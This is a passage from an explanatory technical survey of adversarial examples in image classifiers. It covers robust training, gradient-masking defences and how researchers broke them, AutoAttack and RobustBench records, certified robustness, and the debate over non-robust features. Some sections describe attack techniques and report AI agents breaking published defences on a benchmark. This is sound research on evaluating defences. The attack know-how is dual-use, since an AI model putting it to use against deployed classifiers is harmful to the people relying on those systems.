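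Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues' network would have reached 95.2 percent with ordinary training, so robust training lowered its accuracy by about eight percentage points. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones and found that they were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5 percent, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The second comparison is fairer because it removes most of the effect of network design. The current record holder scores 93.6 percent on unaltered images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

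Many later projects control this trade-off with a loss called TRADES, introduced in 2019. It adds the ordinary loss on the unaltered image to a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions before and after the attack. The penalty is multiplied by a weight β, and a higher β makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Other researchers proposed defences that seemed to avoid these costs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one major conference. The inventors had claimed, without a proof, that these defences were secure against white-box attacks. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the three researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training. One of them was Mądry and colleagues'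 network, whose accuracy stayed at 47 percent.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turned each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten thresholds, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a value of 0.57 exceeds five of them and becomes 1111100000. A value of 0.58 produces the same code, so the gradient is zero and an attacker can't use it to choose a direction. But the full budget of 8/255 raises 0.57 to 0.601, past the sixth threshold, which changes the code and may fool the network.

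The attackers got around this by computing predictions with the real encoding and gradients with a smooth curve in its place. These gradients were only roughly right, but PGD can work with a rough direction. Against this attack, thermometer encoding without adversarial training had a robust accuracy of zero. For defences that randomly resized or altered the image, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws, the same method that produced the printed turtle.

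A network can also mask its gradient by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marks on ballot papers that were so confident they output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the probability left for the wrong classes. If the correct logit leads by 110, that probability is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic and leaves the attack no gradient to follow. One warning sign, seen with one of these classifiers, is that an attack does not consistently get stronger as its budget increases.

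The problem continued after 2018. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and lists hidden gradients among the most common reasons for false claims of robustness.

### A common test

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers would no longer choose and tune the attacks on their own defences. It combines four attacks:

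- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
- The same method with a loss based on differences between logits, divided by another such difference. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves this loss unchanged, so extreme confidence doesn't flatten it.
- An attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- Square Attack, which changes random square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it.

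Combining attacks can greatly lower a network's measured robust accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network had a robust accuracy of 51.31 percent under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43 percent under AutoAttack. According to *RobustBench*, the benchmark that adopted AutoAttack as its standard test, a large-scale study found that AutoAttack lowered almost all of the published figures the study checked.

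Researchers may adapt their defences to a fixed test, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed for one particular defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy known for each model. According to RobustBench, adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised. The benchmark also restricts which models may enter, because AutoAttack is unreliable for networks with zero gradients or random behaviour.

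AI agents might take over some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and counts the defence as broken if the agent cuts its accuracy to less than half. In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of 51 implementations of published defences. Most failures came early, as the agent got only 31 of the defences to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22. It broke 13 of 24 defences that experts had rewritten as exercises, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18.

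By July 2025, an ensemble of agents could break 37 percent of the published defences and 87 percent of the exercises, according to the final version of the benchmark (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Opus 4 alone broke 30 percent of the published defences. These agents are more than a year old, so the figures are best taken as a minimum for what current models can do. Some of the implementations were simplified, so breaking one does not prove that the original defence fails.

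### From 46 to 75 percent

The table shows how the record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has changed. Its figures come from Salvatore and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues, RobustBench's software library, *Auto-ART* (2026), Bartoldson and colleagues, and Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues' *MeanSparse* (2024). Mądry and colleagues tested with PGD, and AutoAttack would probably give a slightly lower figure.

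| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| | Ordinary training, for comparison | 0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD | 45.8% |
| 2019 | 500,000 extra photographs without labels | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% |
| 2023 | A modified architecture | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Size of network and dataset chosen with scaling laws | 73.71% |
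| 2024 | A filter for small variations inside the network | 75.28% |

More data produced much of the improvement. Schmidt and colleagues had given a theoretical reason in 2018, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They studied two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions and proved that one example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one can require a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55. Photographs aren't distributed this way, so the result doesn't predict how much data CIFAR-10 needs, but it shows that robustness can require far more data than accuracy.

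Robust networks behave as if they lack data. Amini and colleagues tested the 2023 network trained on generated images against one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its robust accuracy was 94.69 percent on CIFAR-10's training images but only 73.45 percent on the test images. Much of the resistance it had learned on the training images did not carry over to new images.

CIFAR-10's training set is small, so researchers had to find or make more images. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues collected unlabelled photographs and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Later teams used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on 300 million distinct generated images, 6,000 times the size of the original training set.

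### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the results with

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as N grows and the second shrinks as D grows, but E remains however large both become. B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

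With good generated images, extra computation was best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should grow about threefold. By this standard, the 2023 record network was too large for its dataset. The team trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using more images and the same amount of computation, and its robust accuracy was about one point higher.

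The same equation predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The team's record network took a little over 10²¹. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain and assumes the same family of networks and training method, so a better method could change the estimate.

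### When people also get it wrong

To find out what might cause such a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. The three people averaged about 64 percent accuracy, and GPT-4 reached 44 percent. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

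The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images no longer showed their original class. Some showed nothing recognisable. In 39 percent of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. By definition, the 727 images are not adversarial examples, and excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

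The agreement between the two estimates of 90 percent is weaker evidence than it appears, because all three people belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misjudge some of them even without an attack. Their accuracy on the attacked images was 25 percent lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies that they also got 11 to 15 percent of the unaltered versions wrong. About a third of their errors on the attacked images would therefore have occurred without any attack. The study still shows that a budget of 8/255 can change what people see in such small images, especially when the attack targets a robust network, so a score of 100 percent is not a sensible goal for this benchmark.

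### The 2024 record

Amini and colleagues took Bartoldson and colleagues' already trained network and inserted a filter before each activation function, the simple non-linear step in each layer. The filter replaces any value close to its average with the average itself. The idea is that such small variations carry little information about the picture but can be exploited by an attacker. Accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 93.68 to 93.63 percent, and robust accuracy rose by 1.57 percentage points, or 157 of the 10,000 test images.

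Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter hides part of the gradient because it is flat near the average. They used a much smaller network to check whether the gain in robustness was false. The filter raised that network's robust accuracy from 57.37 to 60.30 percent under Square Attack, which needs no gradient, and from 51.56 to 53.56 percent under an adaptive attack that avoided changes the filter would block.

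These checks make a real gain plausible. The filter also gave an ordinarily trained network almost no protection (at most 0.03 percent accuracy at a budget of 4/255), so it does not by itself hide enough of the gradient to stop AutoAttack's PGD. But the adaptive attack was not run on the record network, and a somewhat better attack could remove its lead of 157 images.

### Why smooth networks may need to be large

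Bubeck and Sellke offered a theoretical reason for size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Their result concerns the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input moves. A low constant means that small perturbations have small effects. For a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise would justify, they proved that, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

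Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof assumes that the data are spread out in a regular way, as in a bell curve, and that the parameters are not extremely large.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n), each made up of 3,072 numbers (d). A network with 50,000 parameters, one per image, may be able to fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant is at least about √3,072, or 55. To bring the bound down to 1, the network needs nd parameters, about 154 million. Fitting the data smoothly can therefore take thousands of times as many parameters as just fitting them. This matches what Mądry and colleagues found when their small networks could learn the ordinary task but not the robust one.

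Meeting the bound is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions. If they vary in about 20, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, the bound requires only about a million parameters. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has some 36 million and still misclassifies every attacked image, so a lack of parameters cannot fully explain why networks aren't robust.

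### A guarantee in place of a test

A known limit on how fast a network's output changes can also prove that the network is robust. If the correct logit exceeds every other by at least m, and no such gap can shrink by more than L per unit of distance, then no perturbation shorter than m/L can change the prediction. *LipShiFT* (2025) builds a vision transformer on this principle, though the model is not yet as accurate as the best certified networks.

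Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the classifier labels thousands of copies of an image, each with different random noise of standard deviation σ, and the most frequent label wins. If p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

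Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 90 percent of the noisy copies "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so R is 0.32. The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noise, one around the original image and one around the altered image. If the perturbation has a length of 0.2, the clouds overlap enough that the classifier must still label at least 68.5 percent of the altered image's noisy copies "cat". The guarantee holds until the perturbation reaches a length of 0.32, where this minimum falls to 50 percent.

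No future attack can overturn this result, but it covers much smaller changes than the benchmark, which allows an L2 length of up to 1.74. A length of 0.32, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only about 1.5/255. Taking more samples helps little. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the share can only be certified to exceed 99.993 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of 0.95. More noise would enlarge the radius but make the images harder to classify. Because p has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and every prediction takes many passes through the network.

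### Outside the budget

Amini and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained network, without their filter, at budgets both below and above the 8/255 used in its training:

| ε | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 77.72% | 68.88% | 49.12% | 28.12% | 11.97% |

Little of the protection remains at 16/255, the budget of the main attacks on commercial vision-language models. Record robust accuracies are also lower on harder datasets. Amini and colleagues reached 44.78 percent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 62.12 percent on ImageNet with half the budget used for CIFAR-100.

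Robustness carries over only partly to other kinds of change. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concludes that adversarially trained networks mainly resist the types of attack they were trained on. *Auto-ART* tested ten networks from the leaderboard under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

The L∞ budget does not cover attackers who change a few pixels completely or use a printed patch. There is no settled way to measure resistance to such attacks. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 networks with attacks that change a small number of pixels, 20 of the 1,024 for the robust networks. Its new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an established combination of attacks failed, and failed in 263 cases where that combination succeeded. RobustBench ranks resistance to common corruptions,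 such as blur and fog, on a separate list.

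## The training set whose labels look wrong to people

In 2019 a group at MIT slightly altered the CIFAR-10 training images and gave each one a label that a person would call wrong. They labelled birds "cat", for example, and deer "dog". A network trained only on these images classified 43.7 percent of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the faint changes carried real information about the classes. It argues that networks are vulnerable because ordinary training uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse.

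### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ  for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images x and their labels y. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

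E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ  for some γ > 0,

where the minimum covers every permitted δ. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second.

Suppose a network has to tell cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two measurements, the animal's shape and a faint texture in its fur. An attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.1.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Value that indicates a cat | +1 | +0.02 |
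| Value that indicates a dog | −1 | −0.02 |
| Images in which it indicates the right animal | 90% | 95% |
| Usefulness | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.7 | −4.1 |

The usefulness of shape is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the attack reduces it by 0.1. Texture must be multiplied by 50 to have a variance of 1, so the same attack reduces its usefulness by 5. If the two measurements err independently, the most accurate rule is to follow texture whenever they disagree. A network that follows this rule is right 95 percent of the time, but an attacker can make it wrong on every image it would otherwise get right. A network that uses only shape is right 90 percent of the time, with or without an attack.

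This resembles the drop in ordinary accuracy that comes with adversarial training, but that drop is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe another two-feature problem in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. A classifier trained in the ordinary way still uses the non-robust feature, because it helps lower the training loss.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

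Nobody can list the features of a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. Their first experiment tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially.
2. Take a training image x, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image step by step until the network's last layer before the output responds to it almost as it does to x. In symbols, minimise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂, where g gives that layer's values and x′ is the changing image.
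4. Label the result with the class of x.
5. Train a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

The starting image is random, so anything left over from it should be unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one.

| Training of the tested network | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
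| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Training on the images rebuilt with the robust network gave the new network some robustness, even though its training included no attacks. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data as well as on the training method. But at an L2 budget of 0.5, the new network had less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, and that budget is less than a third of the L2 length that the usual 8/255 limit allows.

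The control images, rebuilt with the ordinary network, tended to look like their random starting images, so most of them seemed mislabelled to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7 percent of normal test images correctly.

### Two ways of choosing the wrong label

The second experiment produced such images more directly. Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to change each training image, by at most 0.5 in L2 distance, to make an ordinary network assign it to a chosen class t, and then relabelled the image as t. In one version they chose t at random for each image. In the other they always chose the class after the true one in the list, so every bird was labelled "cat". They trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on normal images with the true labels.

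| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random choice of t | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed choice of t | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed choice gives lower accuracy but is the stricter test. In the example with cats and dogs, the attacker gives every cat the texture of a dog and labels it "dog", and does the reverse to every dog. Texture then predicts the label as usual, but cat shapes are labeled "dog" and dog shapes "cat". A network that learns from shape will call normal cats dogs and be right only 10 percent of the time, while one that learns from texture will be right 95 percent of the time. Accuracy well above chance is therefore hard to explain unless the network learned the non-robust feature.

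With a random choice, shape can help. Suppose the attack also shifts shape by 0.1 towards the new label. Leaving aside the few animals with misleading shapes, a cat then has a shape value of 1.1 if it is labelled "cat" and 0.9 if it is labelled "dog". A dog has −0.9 if it is labelled "cat" and −1.1 if it is labelled "dog". The average is +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog", so a network can learn that higher values mean "cat", which is also true of normal animals. With the fixed choice, the images labelled "dog" are all cats with a value of 0.9, so shape can only mislead. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain the difference with a similar example in *Discussion and Author Responses*, which is part of a debate in the online journal Distill about the paper.

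Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*, part of the same debate. Goh trained a simple classifier on each of the two relabelled CIFAR-10 sets, using only ten features known to be robust. On normal test images, it scored 23.5 percent after training on the randomly chosen labels and 6.8 percent, worse than guessing, after training on the labels chosen by a fixed rule. Robust features could therefore account for a good part of the 63.3 percent accuracy with random labels, and more elaborate ones might account for more, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the 43.7 percent with fixed-rule labels.

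A control by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. They made the fixed-choice images with an adversarially trained network, so the small perturbations could not supply the features of the new class. A network trained on those images gave normal test images the true label 5.8 percent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 percent of the time. It had learned to call birds cats, as a person might from the same images. A network trained on the original fixed-choice images gave the shifted label only 16.2 percent of the time.

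*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the result is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too did well on normal test images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the process is the same in both cases. If a mediocre network labels a horse on grass "frog" because many frogs appear against green, a second network can learn from that error that green suggests a frog, which is often true. Wallace's account therefore describes the result differently, but still requires the errors to contain something that helps to classify new images.

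### Why one example fools several networks

If non-robust features are properties of the data, then networks trained separately on similar data should learn many of the same ones. An attacker who reverses the fur texture to fool one network should also fool other networks that rely on that texture. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' examples could fool a network that shared no training images with the one they were made to fool.

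Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries can explain transfer between models only if the data contain some regularity, and non-robust features could be that regularity. Ilyas and colleagues reject the account's emphasis on overfitting, because their perturbations contain information that carries over to new images.

To test the link with transfer, they trained five network designs on the fixed-choice images, made by attacking a ResNet-50. The better a design did on normal test images after this training, the more often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 fooled an ordinarily trained network of that design. Shared features would produce this pattern. But with only five designs, it could partly reflect how closely each one resembles a ResNet-50 in other ways.

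### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful feature of the target class. He trained ten further networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, and searched for the altered image x′ that would

minimise loss(f, x′, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x′, y).

Here f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten other networks, t is the target class and y is the true class. The first term pushes f towards predicting t, while the second keeps the other ten predicting y. A change that contained real evidence for t would tend to push all the networks towards t, so the search avoids such changes.

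Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-choice experiment with these images. The table gives his results for an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| | PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked network gives the target class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A newly trained network gives it too | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the relabelled images: true label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the relabelled images: shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

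His examples fooled the attacked network almost every time, but they did not transfer and taught a new network nothing about the true classes.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem that has no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. The images are all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can withstand changes of 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. When he trained a network until it fitted 99.9 percent of 10,000 such images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, much as Tanay and Griffin's classifier tilted when they forced it to fit pure noise.

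Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had meant to attribute only some adversarial examples to useful features. They argued that because some arise in this way, removing defects such as overfitting will not be enough to make networks robust. They also saw the results as evidence for their explanation of transfer, since the examples without useful features did not transfer and networks learned nothing from them.

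This reply holds up, but one of its supporting arguments is weaker. They argued that their fixed-choice network had learned the non-robust features better than the misleading robust ones, because it predicted the true label 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted label 16.2 percent. In Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD, the result was reversed, with 23.7 percent true labels and 40.4 percent shifted ones. Networks can learn non-robust features even when robust ones indicate a different label, but which kind they learn better depends on the attack and its budget.

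Nakkiran also called the formal definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features under it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, illustrated the problem by combining a robust feature, such as shape, with a fragile quantity unrelated to the label. The combination still correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation, so it counts as useful and non-robust although its only useful part is shape. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but answered that such combinations could not have produced their results. They argued that the attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-choice images would learn to associate shape with the wrong label.

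Nakkiran pointed out that if the perturbations are added but the images keep their correct labels, a network should learn to shift its answers by one class. Someone who can imperceptibly change every training image could therefore sabotage a classifier without changing any labels.

### A measure that separates the two kinds

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They made robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and trained networks on them in several ways, including contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to match differently altered versions of the same picture. They then fitted a simple classifier to what the network had learned. With ordinary training, the non-robust images gave 64.5 percent of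 the accuracy of the original images. With contrastive learning, they gave 7.4 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for the robust images. The researchers call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The results limit how general these features are, but don't contradict the finding that they predict the labels of new images.

The same team found that networks trained on the robust images had little robustness under AutoAttack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues found the same weakness on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). At an L∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 61.6 percent after adversarial training and 2.0 percent after ordinary training on the rebuilt "robust" images. Either the rebuilt images left the network open to the kind of bugs Nakkiran had constructed, or they still contained non-robust features.

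To find out which, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each attacked network from different random starting weights. They averaged the four copies' predictions for the original image and for the altered one, and calculated

score = distance between the two averaged predictions / typical distance between the two classes.

The score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The typical distance is measured between pairs of unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. If altering a cat to pass for a dog moves the averaged predictions by 0.3, and unaltered cats and dogs are 0.6 apart, the score is 0.5. A score near 0 means the other copies hardly respond to the change, which suggests a bug in the attacked network. A score near 1 means they respond as they would to a real picture of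 the new class.

The next table counts successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10, the loosest of three thresholds that the researchers tried, as bugs.

| Training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Bugs at 5/255 | Bugs at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, on "robust" images | 2.0% | 30.9% | 9.6% |
| Adversarial | 61.6% | 42.8% | 36.6% |

For the ordinary network, bugs made up 64.3 percent of the successful examples at a budget of 1/255 but almost none at 8/255. PGD thus produces bugs mainly at small budgets, and it mostly changes shared features once the budget is large enough.

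The network trained on "robust" images failed mainly because of features rather than bugs. As a check, Crawford and colleagues used this network to rebuild the images again. The results resembled their starting images, as they do when an ordinary network guides the process. The researchers conclude that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, which a new network can learn again. Ilyas and colleagues' figures of 48 and 22 percent are compatible with this, because they tested much smaller perturbations. But their first experiment removed less of the non-robust features than its name suggests.

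The two kinds of weakness also respond to different remedies, which is good evidence that the distinction between them is more than a matter of definition. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3 to 27.8 percent and raised robust accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. But the average L∞ change needed to alter the features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

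The score measures only agreement among networks of one design trained on the same images. If they all share a flaw, it will score as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds and warn that the score may fail when repeated training runs give very different networks.

Other researchers have extended the account to new data. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies it to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images that robust networks classify better than ordinary networks do, which suggests that non-robust features can mislead a network without an attacker.

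### Do people respond to the same signals?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people. But if the perturbations carry real information about the target class, people might be slightly sensitive to it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) had already tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed perturbations on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The limit on the perturbations was 32/255, large enough to be visible. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog".

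People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on controls with the same perturbation turned upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of the same design and size. Their team includes all seven of the earlier researchers.

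A perturbation could cause more errors just by hiding important parts of the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues included pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted animal more often than chance, but the effect was significant only when they answered quickly. Without a time limit, the altered pictures generally did not fool people.

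Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used budgets of 2/255 to 16/255. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. The original photograph might show an omelette, so its content could not decide the answer. In other trials they asked which version looked more like a truck, and people's choices changed accordingly, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture could not explain.

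Across all budgets, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50 percent expected from guessing. At 2/255 they chose it 52 percent of the time. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3 percent of the time. People and networks respond in the same direction, but the effect on people is tiny and appears only when they must choose between two almost identical pictures. When people had to name what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16/255.

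The shared direction supports the view that these perturbations contain real features, since a bug in one network would give people no reason to see a cat. We can infer little from it about adversarial examples in general, because both teams computed their perturbations on several networks together, which favours features that the networks share. Nakkiran's method excludes such features.

Evidence from more conspicuous images is mixed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement is weak, depends on which images and answer options the researchers choose, and falls almost to chance when they control for those choices.

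Networks trained to resist attacks do not necessarily classify as people do either. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classifiers' answers. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. Their average had to be half, because every choice matched exactly one classifier in the pair, but one of the four could have done much better than the rest. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent.

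## Two concentric spheres and the argument from high dimension

Nobody can write down the true boundary between photographs of cats and dogs, so it is hard to tell whether a network's weakness comes from the data, the network or the geometry of a space with thousands of dimensions. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, therefore chose a task with a known boundary. Their networks had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger sphere with the same centre. Some networks made almost no errors, but nearly every point they classified correctly was still close to a misclassified one.

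### Errors that random testing missed

Each point is a list of 500 numbers. Its L2 length is either 1 or 1.3 with equal probability, and its direction is random. A classifier can tell the two lengths apart perfectly by checking whether the length exceeds, say, 1.15.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. The network then classified 10 million new points from each sphere without error, so its true error rate is very probably below 1 in 6 million.

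They attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. The altered point therefore stays on its own sphere, so its correct class is certain. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the outer sphere is 0.3 away, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

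A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary is a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid:

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation. The network is right about every point only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. When it trained on an unlimited supply of new points, all of them did, and it had no adversarial examples. When it trained on only a million points, more than half of the coefficients were outside the range, although its estimated error rate was below 1 in 10 billion. For a random point each squared coordinate averages 1/500, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. An attacker moves the point in the directions where the coefficients are too high, and the errors no longer cancel.

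### A cap that reaches the equator

Suppose a network's errors form a cap around the north pole of a sphere of radius 1, and the cap covers 1 percent of the surface. The distance along the surface from a typical point to the cap is 1.37 in three dimensions, but only about 0.10 in 500 dimensions.

This is because the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With n dimensions each square averages 1/n, so a point's typical height above or below the equator is 1/√n. In 500 dimensions that is 0.045, so almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, no matter which point is chosen as the pole. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. The heights follow a bell curve, and 1 percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. To cover 1 percent of the surface, the cap must therefore start at a height of only 2.33 × 0.045, or 0.10.

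| Dimensions | Typical height above or below the equator | Height at which a 1 percent cap starts | Typical distance to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3,072 (as in a CIFAR-10 image) | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A cap is the best arrangement a defender could hope for. An older result in geometry, an isoperimetric inequality, proves that among all regions covering the same share of a sphere, a cap has the greatest average distance from the other points. Gilmer and colleagues used it to prove a limit for every possible model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, then approximately

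average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

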